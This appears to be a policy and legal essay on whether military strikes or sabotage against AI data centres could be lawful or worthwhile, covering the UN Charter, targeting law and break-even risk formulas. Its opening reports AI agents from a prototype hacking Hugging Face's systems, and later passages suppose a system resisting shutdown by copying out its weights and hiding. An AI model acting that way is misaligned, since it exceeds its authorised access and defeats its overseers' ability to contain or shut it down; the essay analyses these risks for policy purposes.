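A military strike would not have helped at any point in the incident. While the agents were active, Hugging Face could not tell whose models they were, and the computers it could see them using were its own or belonged to other online services. Bombing those computers would have harmed the victims. By the time OpenAI had identified its models as the source, the intrusion was over, and OpenAI was willing to turn off the prototype.

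The delay in identifying the source also shows how force could be used against the wrong target. Tom's Hardware, in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, counts the delay from the weekend of the attack. If the agents had broken into a military network, officials might have spent those days suspecting a rival state, and might have retaliated against an innocent government. RAND based some of its "Day After AGI" exercises on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Smith, Boudreaux, Vermeer and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, found that identifying the attacker was one of the main needs in that scenario.

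Earlier detection would have been more useful than weapons. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during tests, so other developers need better monitoring too.

All this is weak evidence about a far more capable system. The agents pursued a narrow goal, and nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that the prototype copied its weights to computers outside OpenAI's control. A system that tried to avoid shutdown could have used the six days between the end of the intrusion and OpenAI's discovery to hide or spread. A system that hid successfully would not appear in any incident report, so the known cases may make containment look easier than it is.

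The outside evidence is also limited. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The two organisations therefore could not check most of the earlier warning signs or how well OpenAI responded afterwards.

### When force could stop a running system

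Force would be more useful if the operators could not or would not turn the system off. A company might refuse to believe that its system was dangerous, for example, or criminals might be running a stolen copy. A government could usually send police and engineers to disconnect a site in its own country from the network and shut off its power, including the backup generators. It would need soldiers only if armed people resisted. An air strike makes more sense if the site is in another country whose government refuses to act, but it carries much the same risk of war as a strike on a rival's AI project.

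The attacker would also have to know where every copy was, and there would have to be very few copies. The table gives the chance of destroying all of them if each attack independently has a 90 or 99 per cent chance of destroying its copy.

| Number of copies | Each attack 90 per cent likely to succeed | Each attack 99 per cent likely to succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 73% | 97% |
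| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |

These chances are too high if the attacker has overlooked a copy. A single surviving copy could replace the others if it had enough computing power. If the number of copies doubled every day, destroying 90 per cent of them would set the system back by just over three days.

The most capable models need many advanced chips to run well, which helps defenders somewhat because governments could monitor or shut down the large sites that house those chips. But storing a copy of the weights doesn't require such chips, so a copy could stay hidden until someone, or another copy of the system, found the hardware to run it.

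Military force may also be too slow. In the earlier example, the system could send out a complete copy of its weights in a little over two hours. Armed forces could hardly confirm a report, get a political decision and reach a distant target in that time unless they had planned for it. Disconnecting the site would be faster, and the operator could reverse it if the alarm proved false.

Force is most likely to work against a system that runs at one known site and is already cut off from the outside world. But an isolated system can do less harm, which gives governments more time to try inspections, negotiations or cutting the power. Military action would be harder to avoid if another country protected the site and planned to reconnect the system. A strike might then destroy the only copies, but it would also be an attack on that country.

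## What the law on the use of force permits

An attack on a foreign data centre must comply with both the law on going to war, which rests on the United Nations Charter and customary international law, and the law on the conduct of war, usually called the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law. The law of armed conflict binds aggressor and victim equally, so a state can carry out unlawful strikes while fighting in lawful self-defence, or wage an illegal war even if it aims carefully at a military target.

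### Whether a state may attack at all

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any other state. The Charter makes two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force to deal with a threat to international peace, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A government may also invite foreign forces onto its territory, for example to help shut down a runaway AI system.

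The Charter's ban on threats is a problem for MAIM. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. A government that threatened to bomb any data centre that crossed its red line might therefore violate the Charter even if it never attacked. The court declined to rule on nuclear deterrence as a general policy, so a vaguer warning would be harder to call unlawful.

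A rival that trains a dangerous model has not attacked anyone. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice found that a state's armaments are limited only by rules the state has accepted. No treaty yet restricts the size of AI training runs, so China and the United States may both lawfully train models of any size, even ones that could serve as powerful weapons.

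Some lawyers read Article 51 literally and say a state must wait until an attack has begun. Others say it may act shortly beforehand, and usually cite the *Caroline* case. In December 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He wrote that Britain also had to show that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive.

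A training run that lasts for months leaves plenty of time for deliberation, so a government that attacked because it feared what its rival might do with the finished model would fail Webster's test. It would have a much better case if the rival had finished the system and was preparing to use it within days to disable the government's nuclear forces. The government could then rely on the ordinary rule on imminent attacks, with no special doctrine for AI, because the strike on its nuclear forces would be the imminent attack.

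Self-defence must also be proportionate, using no more force than the defence needs, and necessary, meaning that nothing milder would stop the attack. Strikes that only delay an AI project fit these tests poorly. A single raid on one data centre might be proportionate, but it would probably not stop the project, so the attacker would struggle to justify it as necessary. In the strike model, the campaigns that cause long delays involve dozens of sites and possibly years of bombing, which would be very hard to present as a limited response to an attack that had not happened.

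The Charter is even harder to apply to an AI system that has escaped control, because the system may attack without anyone's orders. The United States claims a right to strike armed groups in countries that are unwilling or unable to stop them, as it did in Syria from 2014, but many governments dispute that claim. Striking a country because software was running there, with no armed group behind it, would require an even broader claim.

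### The Security Council's answer on Osirak

The closest legal precedent for a preventive strike on a technology project is Israel's raid on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981. Israel told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defence, and that this right had widened as weapons became more destructive. On 19 June, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487. The Council strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter, called on Israel not to repeat it and recognised Iraq's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. It also found that Iraq was entitled to redress, but imposed no sanctions.

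Council members voted for different reasons. The British ambassador said there had been no instant or overwhelming necessity, which is Webster's test. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. The resolution therefore does not settle whether a preventive strike could ever be lawful, but it does show that all fifteen members, including Israel's closest ally, rejected the claim when the reactor was unfinished and diplomacy was still possible.

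Someone defending a strike on an AI project could point out that no inspectors visit AI laboratories, so a worried government has fewer peaceful ways to find out what a rival is doing. Iraq, by contrast, belonged to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and accepted international inspections, and the Council described the raid as a serious threat to that inspection system. But the lack of inspections also helps the rival's case, since it has not broken any promise or evaded any inspection.

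### Whether catastrophic risk should loosen the test

The best argument for a looser test is that Webster's rule works only if a state can safely wait. In most conflicts, a defender that waits until troops mass at the border can still fight, and it learns more about its enemy's intentions in the meantime. But a superintelligent system might be able to escape or disarm every opponent soon after completion, in which case the last chance to stop it would come while it was still in training and looked harmless. A mistake could also be permanent. On this view, a threat should count as imminent when the last realistic chance to prevent the harm is about to pass, even if the harm is further off.

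This idea has some support outside AI. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed that governments judge imminence partly by the probability and scale of an attack and by whether they will have another chance to act. But he was writing about terrorist groups, and still required that an armed attack be expected. In 1996 the International Court of Justice left open whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons if its survival were at stake. But the court was considering which weapons a state may use in self-defence, and did not give a state in grave danger the right to attack someone who was not attacking it.

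Critics of a looser test reply that every state could claim the exception. In 2004 a panel convened by Kofi Annan, then the UN secretary-general, considered preventive force against grave threats that are not yet imminent. It said a state with good evidence should take the matter to the Security Council, and rejected unilateral action because "allowing one to so act is to allow all". An exception for AI would be especially easy to abuse, because nobody can verify a forecast of superintelligence and the government making the forecast would also decide whether to attack. China and the United States could each use the exception today to justify attacking the other's laboratories.

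Even sincere governments would make mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that five governments each have a 2 per cent chance per year of wrongly concluding that a rival is about to build a deadly system. Over ten years, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 64 per cent. A rule that lets governments attack on the basis of such conclusions could cause a war even if each government were usually right.

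The looser test would also let both sides claim self-defence at once. If Chinese leaders believed they had one last chance to act and readied their missiles, American leaders would see an attack that was imminent in the ordinary sense and could claim a right to strike first.

These objections are strong against a general licence to attack but weaker against a narrow exception that would apply only after independent inspectors had confirmed the danger. A state with such a finding, however, could take it to the Security Council, which can already authorise force. The main obstacle there is political, because China and the United States are permanent members and can veto any resolution against themselves. The Council could therefore act against a small country's project but not against the two countries most likely to build superintelligence.

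### What Article XII of the draft treaty could change

The MIRI researchers try to solve this problem with a draft treaty. Article XII states that building superintelligence anywhere threatens every member, and so treats an attack on such a project as self-defence. The *Caroline* test requires the rival's attack to be imminent, whereas Article XII requires only that the prohibited work be about to start, which could be years before any harm.

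Members of the draft treaty could argue that they had consented in advance to military action under Article XII. A similar clause in a 1960 treaty let Britain, Greece and Turkey each "take action" to uphold the constitutional settlement in Cyprus. Turkey relied on it when it invaded in 1974, while Greece and Cyprus denied that the words permitted force. Article XII avoids that dispute because it explicitly lists military action. It would not settle what happens if the member under attack objects at the time, since consent normally has to be genuine and a state can usually withdraw it. The draft tries to preserve the right to take military action even against a state that has left the treaty.

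Article XII cannot authorise force against a state that never signed, because a treaty does not bind a state without its consent. Article 103 of the Charter also gives Charter duties priority over any other agreement, so signatories cannot release one another from the duty they owe to a non-signatory under Article 2(4). An attack on a non-signatory would still need the Security Council's approval or a valid claim of self-defence.

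The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite do not supply the missing legal basis. The Security Council imposed the UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea, and its decisions bind all UN members. Their other examples are Stuxnet, the 2025 strikes on Iran and Operation Desert Fox, in which the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. These cases show that powerful states have used force against weapons programmes, but nobody publicly offered a legal defence of Stuxnet, and other governments disputed the claim that earlier Council resolutions permitted Desert Fox.

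Article XII could still affect the law indirectly. If most countries joined and openly accepted its reading of self-defence, their conduct might in time change customary law on imminence. Inspectors' findings would also give the Security Council better evidence when deciding whether to authorise force against a non-signatory, though the Council's resolution, rather than the treaty, would make the attack lawful.

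### Whether a data centre is a military target

Even a state with a valid claim of self-defence is limited in what it may attack. A strike on another country would itself start an armed conflict, so the law of armed conflict would apply to that strike. Much of the recent work on how that law treats data centres began with Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres, which The Intercept (2026) described as the first deliberate attacks on private data centres in military history. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a detailed analysis by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt in Just Security, examines the strikes themselves and leaves aside whether Iran had any right to use force.

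The law divides objects into military objectives and civilian objects, and forbids attacks on the civilian ones. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

This definition does not include danger to humanity. A laboratory that trained a potentially catastrophic model for commercial customers, with no military use planned, would be a civilian object, whatever the attacker feared. *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Schmitt 2026) states that infrastructure loses its protection only when it meets both parts of the test. An attacker also could not treat a rival's whole AI industry as one target. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law*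 describes Schmitt's position as requiring lawyers to judge each facility separately and not to count economic, financial or psychological gains as military advantage.

The United States takes a broader view of which economic targets may be attacked, including oil that pays for an enemy's war. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* discusses the dispute over this view. Even the American view would not easily cover an AI company's data centre before a war, because the data centre would not yet be helping to sustain one.

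Many frontier AI companies do work for armed forces. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) notes that OpenAI removed its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, that Meta began giving defence agencies access to its models later that year, and that Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons in 2025. A data centre would plainly contribute to military action if it ran military planning software, processed intelligence or was training a model for use in combat. But a contract between a company and a defence ministry is not enough, because the site itself must be serving the military or going to serve it. A site also does not qualify just because it once trained a military model that it no longer supports.

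American rules generally require cloud contractors to keep government data inside the United States or on defence department premises, unless an official approves an exception. Klonowska and Schmitt therefore doubt that the Gulf data centres that Iran hit held the most sensitive American military data, though they could not rule out some military use. The same rules could make data centres inside the United States easier to justify as targets than those in the Gulf.

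Iranian state television first said that the strikes were meant to find out what role the data centres played in supporting the enemy. An attacker must establish this before striking, and the prevailing rule is to treat an object as civilian in cases of doubt. Lawfare reports a different Iranian argument, that American forces had used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations. That would have been a proper ground for attack if it was true and Iran had good evidence for it.

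Such evidence is hard to get because, as Buzatu explains, cloud companies move work between sites according to demand and hide the details for security reasons, so outsiders can seldom tell what a given building is doing at any moment. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) considers the Iranian attacks likely war crimes, while Klonowska and Schmitt think the public evidence is too limited for a firm conclusion. Their caution seems better founded, since no one has published what ran on the servers or what Iran knew.

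Experts are similarly uncertain about whether Ukraine's strikes on Yandex were lawful. In an article republished as Fakti.bg's *Data Center Strikes*, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute says such strikes probably violate humanitarian law. According to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupt services in Russia*, the legal scholar Kubo Mačák says that storing military intelligence or powering military AI might make a data centre a lawful target, but that hosting propaganda accounts alone would not.

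### Civilian users and knock-on harm

A building that is a military objective may also serve thousands of civilian customers. Suppose that 50 of its 1,000 server racks run military planning software and the rest hold hospital records, bank accounts and a commercial AI model. A missile would probably ruin all 1,000 racks. According to the Just Security analysis, the United States and Israel regard an indivisible building as one military objective, so damage to the civilian racks inside does not count against the attack, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says the attacker should count it.

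The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* goes further, calling for separate assessments of the building's structure, its servers, and its data and applications. This is easier to apply to a cyberattack that can disable selected servers than to a bomb that cannot target them individually.

The attacker must then apply the rule of proportionality, which forbids excessive civilian harm, but lawyers disagree about which kinds of harm to include.

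| Expected harm | Does it count against the attack? |
| --- | --- |
| Civilian technicians die in the building | Yes |
| Patients die because a hospital loses its systems | Yes, if the attacker could foresee it |
| Civilian servers burn in the same building | The ICRC says yes; the United States and Israel say no |
| Civilian data disappears | Disputed |
| Civilian systems stop working without physical damage | Unsettled |
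| Customers cannot use their bank for two days | No, unless it leads to physical harm such as severe hunger |

Much of the disruption in the Gulf would fall in the bottom row. Inverarity (2026) reports in *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat* that mobile and telephone banking failed intermittently at Emirates NBD and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, and that the taxi and delivery service Careem took 48 hours to recover fully. This kind of loss adds nothing to the legal calculation, however many people suffer it. The law also requires an attacker to consider only harm it can foresee, and an attacker may know little about which hospitals rely on a building.

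For AI projects, the more important side of the comparison is military advantage, which means hindering the enemy's operations or helping one's own. An attacker who believes that a strike would prevent human extinction is not allowed to count those future lives as military advantage. Only the effect on the fighting counts, and that could be small if the enemy's armed forces barely use the site.

*Clouds of war*, published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), holds that backups should not affect whether destroying a site offers a definite military advantage. Klonowska and Schmitt agree that a site with backups can still be a target, but would give less weight to the military advantage of destroying it when judging proportionality. Keeping copies of a military model in several countries therefore reduces the civilian harm an attacker may lawfully cause at any one site.

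### Precautions by the attacker and the defender

An attacker must take all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce civilian harm. If it could gain the same advantage by hacking the military servers to disable them, or by hitting only the hall that houses them, it should do so. Article XII's duty to limit civilian harm is weaker in one respect, because it gives way to the needs of the mission. The law forbids an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm, even if the mission cannot succeed without the attack, and the draft treaty could not remove that limit.

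Defending states must also take feasible steps to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest keeping military work out of civilian data centres, or at least away from servers that hold health or banking data. South Korea built a separate military data centre, and a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. A state that has no such facility, or wants the better chips that commercial companies own, may find separation impractical.

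Governments have to decide early where to site large data centres and how to protect them, because they can hardly move one once a war begins. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) warn in *Data Centers at War* that these peacetime decisions may determine the risks civilians face later. In *Before the fighting begins* (2026), the ICRC likewise urges governments to plan military sites with civilians in mind.

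Delaney's advice to put AI data centres in remote places fits this duty well. Spreading AI work across many shared sites might make the project harder to destroy, but if the military used the project, more civilian buildings could become targets. A defender's failure to separate military and civilian sites would not free the attacker from its own obligations.

### Sabotage below the level of an armed attack

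Cyber sabotage is attractive partly because it may not give the victim a right to respond with force. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice distinguished armed attacks from less serious uses of force by their scale and effects, and only an armed attack permits force in self-defence. The United States does not accept this distinction and claims that any unlawful use of force can justify a forceful response. Chinese sabotage that fell short of an armed attack under the court's test might therefore still justify force under the American view.

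The *Tallinn Manual*, an independent expert study of cyber operations, compares their effects with those of physical weapons. Some of its contributors thought Stuxnet amounted to an armed attack because it broke centrifuges. By the same reasoning, code that overheated thousands of AI chips until they failed would probably be a use of force, and perhaps an armed attack. Corrupted data that spoiled a training run but left the chips intact would be harder to classify. France has said that a cyber operation can be a use of force without physical damage, but there is no general agreement on this.

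Sabotage that falls short of force can still be illegal. A state may not coerce another in matters the other is free to decide, which normally include what research its companies do. Many governments also think that interfering with computers in another country violates its sovereignty, though Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that such interference could break. International law has no general ban on spying, so states are freer to watch an AI project than to damage it.

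A treaty could affect the legality of responses short of force more than it affects the legality of air strikes. A state may respond to another's unlawful act with countermeasures, which are normally illegal steps taken to make the offender comply. Countermeasures may not involve force. Training a large model breaks no rule today, so it cannot justify them. But if a member of the MIRI treaty exceeded the training limit, other members might lawfully disrupt its computers, provided they caused no physical damage. They would not have that right against a country that had never accepted the limit.

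Secrecy makes these rules harder to enforce. Article 51 requires a state that acts in self-defence to report its actions to the Security Council, which a covert saboteur will not want to do. The victim must also identify the saboteur before it can respond lawfully.

Once an armed conflict begins, the difficulty is deciding what counts as an attack. UNIDIR (2026) finds that states still disagree about what "attack" means in cyber operations and whether data is an object. The ICRC's *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* (2026) also treats it as an open question whether operations that disable systems without damaging them are attacks. A model's weights are data, so if data is not an object, an operation that erased the weights and harmed nothing else might fall outside the rules on attacks, even though the weights could be worth more to the developer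 than the building that houses them.

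## Weighing military remedies against the security they produce

A government that attacks an AI project to protect its people also puts them in danger, mainly from retaliation. Under what could be called the net-security principle, it should attack only if doing so removes more danger than it creates. Hardly anyone would reject this principle. Yudkowsky could accept it as readily as his critics, because he thinks superintelligence is a greater danger than nuclear war. People disagree mostly about how large each danger is.

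Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country should judge its AI strategy by its benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption. He is writing about a country's own use of AI, but the same test works for an attack on another country's AI. Mazarr discusses force more directly in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks AI will bring a series of separate dangers that strikes on a rival's data centres could not remedy, and he calls such strikes "impractical and profoundly risky".

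### The break-even method

Security economists have a way to make this comparison when nobody knows the probabilities. The political scientist John Mueller (not RAND's Karl Mueller) and Mark Stewart used it in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011) to assess American spending against terrorism. They argued that people should have asked whether the extra safety was worth the cost, rather than whether the spending had made the country safer, because even one guard at one door does that.

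Mueller and Stewart calculate the benefit of a security measure by multiplying three numbers: the probability of a successful attack without the measure, the losses from such an attack, and the share of the risk that the measure removes. They use this to calculate how likely an attack would have to be for the benefit to equal the cost.

By 2009, American governments were spending about $75 billion a year more on homeland security than before the attacks of September 2001. Mueller and Stewart generously assumed that this removed 45 per cent of the risk. If a typical attack caused $100 million in losses, the spending would break even only if it stopped 1,667 attacks a year ($75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45)), or more than four a day. If the attack was a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that caused $5 trillion in losses, stopping one every 30 years would be enough. Readers can judge whether either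 figure is plausible without knowing the true probability of an attack.

An attack on an AI project needs a longer formula, because its main cost is another risk. The attack is worthwhile if

p × L > C + q × W + S.

Here p is the fall in the probability of an AI catastrophe, and L is the loss from that catastrophe. C is the direct cost of the attack, q is the added probability of war, and W is the loss from that war. S is the side effects, such as greater secrecy and lost cooperation. If a race to superintelligence might lead to war anyway, q includes only the extra risk from attacking. The value of p must also account for the chance that the attack fails, so an attack with an even chance of gaining two years counts as a gain of one year.

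An example with invented numbers shows how the formula works. Suppose that an attack delays superintelligence by two years, that each year of delay cuts the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, and that war would be half as bad as the catastrophe. If we ignore direct costs and side effects, the attack breaks even when it raises the risk of war by four percentage points, twice the two-point cut in the risk of catastrophe. If war would be only a hundredth as bad, the break-even increase would be 200 percentage points, which is impossible, so even a certain war would not outweigh the benefit.

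The table gives the break-even risk of war for other assumptions, still with a two-year delay.

| Fall in catastrophe risk per year of delay | War as bad as the catastrophe | War half as bad | War a tenth as bad | War a hundredth as bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 points | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2% | 20% |
| 1 point | 2% | 4% | 20% | No limit |
| 3 points | 6% | 12% | 60% | No limit |

Two people could therefore agree about how an attack would be carried out, how long a delay it would cause and how likely it was to start a war, and still reach opposite conclusions. They would only have to disagree about how bad a nuclear war is compared with an AI catastrophe, or about what people would do with two extra years.

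### How bad a war would be by comparison

Counting deaths is the simplest way to compare the two losses. If a nuclear war killed 400 million people and an AI catastrophe killed all eight billion, the war would be a twentieth as bad by that measure, and the break-even risk in the example would be 40 per cent. Many people would find that shockingly high, but it follows from the assumptions.

Someone who also cares about the people who might live in future centuries would put the war's relative loss lower still, because humanity could recover from a war but not from extinction. However, a nuclear war might also end civilisation permanently. If the chance of that were one in ten, the war would be at least a tenth as bad as extinction, even for someone who cared only about the distant future. That person could use the table's last column only if they were confident that humanity would almost always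 recover from a nuclear war.

The comparison changes if a government fears a rival's dominance more than it fears extinction. War could easily be worse than dominance. If war were twice as bad, the break-even risk in the example would fall to 1 per cent.

Delaney, like Fearon, doubts that even superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. If a superintelligent opponent sent swarms of tiny drones to block the missile launchers, the drones would probably miss some, and dozens of warheads might survive. If deterrence held, coming second in AI would be a smaller loss, and avoiding it would justify less risk of war.

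In one of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, Predd and colleagues found that participants who expected AGI to give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. Participants' estimates of how much time the government had depended partly on how they defined AGI. The more aggressive response would also have required officials to bypass the government's usual procedures. This combination is worrying because those procedures give diplomats, lawyers and intelligence analysts a chance to question an estimate before anyone acts on it.

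### What the delay is worth

According to the paper on the strike model, an attack would probably make the time it gains less useful for safety research or negotiation. A government that had just lost its data centres would rush to catch up, and its researchers would be very unlikely to share safety results with the country that bombed them. If each year of delay then cut the risk from AI by only 0.1 percentage points, the break-even risk of war would fall from 4 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

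The attacked government might continue its project in secret, as Iraq did with its nuclear programme after Osirak, and drop safety checks to make up for lost time. If this raised the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, it would cancel the whole benefit of the delay, and even a very small added risk of war would make the attack harmful on balance.

The attack must also delay the project that would otherwise finish first. If American companies are ahead and keep working, bombing their Chinese competitors would not delay the first superintelligence. The attack might prevent Chinese dominance, but it would give researchers no extra time to prevent a loss of control over American AI. To gain that time, the attacker would have to stop its own companies as well, as Yudkowsky proposes.

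If each year of delay cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and war were half as bad as the catastrophe, the strike model's range of roughly one to five years would give break-even risks of war of 2 to 10 per cent. But longer delays require larger attacks, which are more likely to start a war. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a covert operation gains six months and adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk of war, while a bombing campaign gains three years and adds 10 points. The covert operation cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 points and adds a war risk equivalent to 0.25 points, so it reduces the total danger. The bombing campaign cuts the risk of catastrophe by 3 points but adds the equivalent of 5, so it increases the total danger. A government that could justify the first attack would still have to justify each enlargement separately.

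### Tiny or unknown probabilities

Worst-case thinking can justify either attacking an AI project or leaving it alone. The worst result of leaving it alone is that superintelligence kills everyone, and the worst result of attacking it is a nuclear war that ends civilisation, so a leader's decision would depend on which of the two they considered. Some people still argue that leaders should concentrate on preventing the worst outcome, because nobody knows the probabilities of these outcomes or because the probabilities are too small to be useful. Mueller and Stewart discuss the same argument about nuclear terrorism and quote the security analyst Bruce Schneier, who objects that worst-case thinking "can be used to support any position or its opposite".

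American officials sometimes made a subtler version of this mistake. They scored possible terrorist targets out of 80 for vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and out of 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added the scores when they should have multiplied them. A target that nobody would ever attack could score 80 out of 100. An official who rated foreign AI projects this way might rank a hopeless one near the top because of what superintelligence could do if the project succeeded.

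Mueller and Stewart had better evidence about terrorism than anyone has about superintelligence. They could use decades of attack records and check their estimates against the insurance market. In 2009, the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year. They infer from this that insurers put the chance of an attack on the property below one in 30,000. No company sells insurance against human extinction, because no one would survive to make a claim. Estimates of AI risk therefore depend on individual judgement and vary widely.

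Even so, the method can rule some plans out. Suppose a president's advisers can agree only that each year of delay would cut the risk of catastrophe by between zero and two percentage points, and that war would be at least a tenth as bad as the catastrophe and at most equally bad. For a two-year delay, the break-even risk of war could then be anything from zero to 40 per cent. A plan with a 50 per cent chance of starting a war would fail on all these assumptions. A plan with a 3 per cent chance would pass on some and fail on others, so the advisers would need better evidence before they could recommend it on these grounds.

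Very small probabilities cause a different problem. Someone who thinks extinction is ten million times as bad as nuclear war would accept the certainty of nuclear war to cut the risk of extinction by one in a million. That reasoning would justify almost any attack on almost any AI project. The ratio is probably too high. If a nuclear war has at least a one in a hundred chance of causing extinction, extinction can be at most a hundred times as bad as the war. The same reduction in extinction risk would then justify no more than a one in 10,000 risk of war.

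Leaders also have little incentive to estimate carefully. Mueller and Stewart cite the journalist James Fallows's observation that a politician who supports extravagant measures against terrorism can never be proved wrong. If no attack follows, the politician can say the measures worked, and if one does, that the country needed more of them. A leader who bombed an AI project could likewise credit the strike for every year without a catastrophe. Nobody could observe what would have happened otherwise, so the next leader would learn little from the result.

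### What if the rival uses the same rule?

Like a looser legal test for self-defence, the formula is open to every government, including the one whose data centres are the target.

Two attacks that each seem worthwhile can be too dangerous together. Suppose that China and the United States each plan an attack that would add 3 per cent to the risk of war, and each expects its own attack to delay the first superintelligence by two years. The risk from each attack is below the 4 per cent break-even point in the original example. If both go ahead, they add about 6 per cent to the risk of war, but the first superintelligence still arrives only two years late because the two projects are delayed at the same time. The combined risk is above the break-even point, so the two attacks make the world less safe even though each government applied the rule correctly to its own attack.

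A government should therefore ask what would happen if its rivals knew its rule and copied it. A rival that expected an attack whenever the calculation supported one would have reason to hide its progress or strike first. It might also plant false evidence that a third country had a dangerous project. The added risk belongs in q, and it begins when the government adopts the policy, even if it never attacks.

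The objection shows that a government cannot justify a general policy of attack by weighing the harms and benefits of a single operation. It does not show that force is always wrong, because a government might face an exceptional danger that few others could claim to face. The objection is also weaker against an attack on a small country that cannot retaliate and has no powerful ally.

### Limits on chips

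An attack also has to be better than other ways of gaining the same security. Mueller and Stewart note that moving a few billion dollars from counterterrorism to vaccination could save far more lives. With AI, limiting the risk of war matters more than saving money. Governments frightened enough to accept a 4 per cent chance of nuclear war would presumably also be willing to fund a great deal of safety research and strictly limit their own companies.

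Export controls already slow China's AI developers somewhat, but they account for only part of the gap with American developers. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that China's best models lagged the American frontier by several months or more. He attributed Chinese laboratories' shortage of compute to both export controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

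Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, explains why export controls delay others for only a limited time. Once one developer has demonstrated a capability, better hardware, better algorithms and the spread of knowledge make it cheaper for others to reproduce. Export controls raise the cost again, which matters most to those who could only just afford the capability. If the cost halved every year, a control that doubled it would delay them by one year, and one that quadrupled it would delay them by two. Destroying a data centre also raises the cost temporarily, so the delay it produces is limited for the same reason.

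Sytsma recommends using the delay to build defences around the other things a person needs to cause harm with AI. Terrorists with an AI-designed virus, for instance, would still need materials and a laboratory, which governments could control long after the AI had become common. This is a sensible use of a delay if the danger is misuse, but the equivalent for a superintelligence acting on its own is less clear.

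By the earlier arithmetic, stricter enforcement of export controls might set China back by about six months. If that cut the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point, it would be worth an added risk of war of up to 1 per cent. The same limit would apply to an air strike that gained six months, but a strike would be far more likely to exceed it. The exercise in which a chip blockade raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan suggests that export controls can be dangerous too. They also do nothing to slow American companies, so their effect on the risk of loss of control depends on whether those companies use their lead to be more careful.

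Anthropic argues that tighter controls could give democracies a "commanding lead by 2028" and avoid a destabilising race in which China is close behind. The company competes with Chinese developers and would profit from such a lead, though that does not make its argument wrong. A larger lead might well relieve some of the pressure on American developers to hurry, but the theory of preventive war suggests that such a lead would also make Chinese leaders more afraid of falling permanently behind. Controls could therefore reduce the risk of an AI accident while increasing the risk of war, and the formula has to include both effects.

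### Resilience

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes a strategy that Mazarr calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and might cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would gather as much intelligence as it could about AI progress, misuse and signs of lost control. It would also keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind.

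The plan centres on resilience. Besides protecting its data centres, the United States would improve cybersecurity and prepare its infrastructure and population to carry on during disruptions. Mazarr wants to recreate the Cold War's assured retaliation, whose logic he thinks MAIM reverses. He accepts that promises alone would not be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little.

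Resilient Equilibrium does not delay AI, so its main effects are to make a catastrophe less damaging and war less likely. A measure that makes war less likely has a negative q in the formula, which counts as a benefit. If the strategy cut the risk of war by one percentage point, and war were half as bad as an AI catastrophe, that reduction would be worth as much as the six months of delay in the export control example. The strategy would also be useful even if superintelligence never arrived.

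The weakness of Mazarr's plan is that it assumes gradual and uneven progress. He concedes that the position could change if a single profound threshold appeared and one side suddenly faced strategic defeat. Better cybersecurity and spare generators might get a country through a series of AI-assisted attacks, but they would probably not stop a system that could outwit every government at once. Continued American investment might even bring such a system sooner. The plan also has some internal tension, since the United States would hide its own data centres while trying to learn as much as possible about China's. If China did the same, both countries would know less about the threat they faced.

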